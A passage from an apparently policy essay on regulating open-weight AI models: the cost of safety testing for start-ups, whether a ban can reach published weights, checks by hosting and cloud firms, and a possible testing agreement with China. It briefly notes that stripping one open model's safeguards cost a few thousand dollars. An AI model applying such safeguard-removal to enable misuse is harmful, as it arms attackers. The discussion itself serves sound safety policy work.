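Brookings warns that American rules penalising open weights would favour closed companies. A large company can spread the cost of lawyers and testers over billions of dollars in sales, while a start-up that gives its model away has much less money to pay them.

All three proposals can limit this burden by focusing on the most capable models. Ai2's small Olmicro models would need little or no testing under any of them. Amodei's version expressly exempts less capable models developed by start-ups and universities. The EU's threshold has a similar effect, since few small developers can afford to train a model with 10²⁵ operations.

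The computing needed to test an altered copy is also cheap compared with training. Stripping GLM-5.3's safeguards cost Anthropic a few thousand dollars, while training even the much smaller Olmo 3 Think cost millions. Expert staff cost more than the computing, especially for biology tests. Governments could pay for the staff and run the tests themselves, as the British and American institutes already do for some models.

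The remaining case is a small company with a model near the frontier. It would face the full tests, and it should, because an attacker can misuse a downloaded model regardless of the size of the company that built it. But the government could at least publish its rules, since a start-up cannot budget for a secret test. Anthropic, which has far more money, also asked for a transparent process after its own experience in June.

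### Can a ban reach published weights?

The harder objection is about enforcement. MacCarthy quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who says that weights spread worldwide within minutes, so an American ban would stop only law-abiding companies and researchers. MacCarthy replies that governments ban guns and many other things that criminals can still get. People need somewhere to download and run a model, and American law can reach Hugging Face, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The ban would drive a dangerous model into the same underground markets as stolen credit cards, where ordinary users would seldom look for it.

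Other writers also focus on these intermediaries. Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that controls can still work after a model is published, but only at the right chokepoints. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) opposes export controls altogether, but it also argues that the firms that provide access to models are often best placed to act. Tse and colleagues suggest that hosts check who their customers are and watch for misuse.

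How much this would achieve depends on the model's size and who the attacker is. Most criminals would have to rent the hardware for a model as large as GLM-5.2, so checks by cloud companies could stop some of them. Others would rent from a company abroad or use stolen accounts. A foreign intelligence service has its own machines. Small models run on a laptop, where no cloud company would see them. MacCarthy is therefore right that a ban would reduce access, but wrong to suggest that people would have to use a service within American reach. ModelScope, a Chinese site, hosts many of the same models as Hugging Face.

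A ban would also work much better before a model is published than after, but the United States can restrict Chinese models only after they are published. British and American testers examined Kimi K3 before its release and could have warned companies if it was dangerous, but they had no power to stop Moonshot from publishing it. They also could not fine-tune a copy to see what it would do without its safeguards.

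MacCarthy proposes an agreement with China, limited to dangers that both countries want to avoid, such as biological weapons. He would require any model sold in the United States to pass the tests, which would give the American government something to bargain with. Hedlin compares sharing safety methods to the help the United States gave the Soviet Union, and later Russia, on nuclear safety. Either government could test the other country's published models, but by then it would be too late to withhold them. To be useful, the agreement would have to cover tests on unpublished weights, and a Chinese company may be as reluctant to give its weights to American officials as Anthropic would be to give Claude's to Chinese officials. Each country could instead test its own developers' models by an agreed method and share the results before release.
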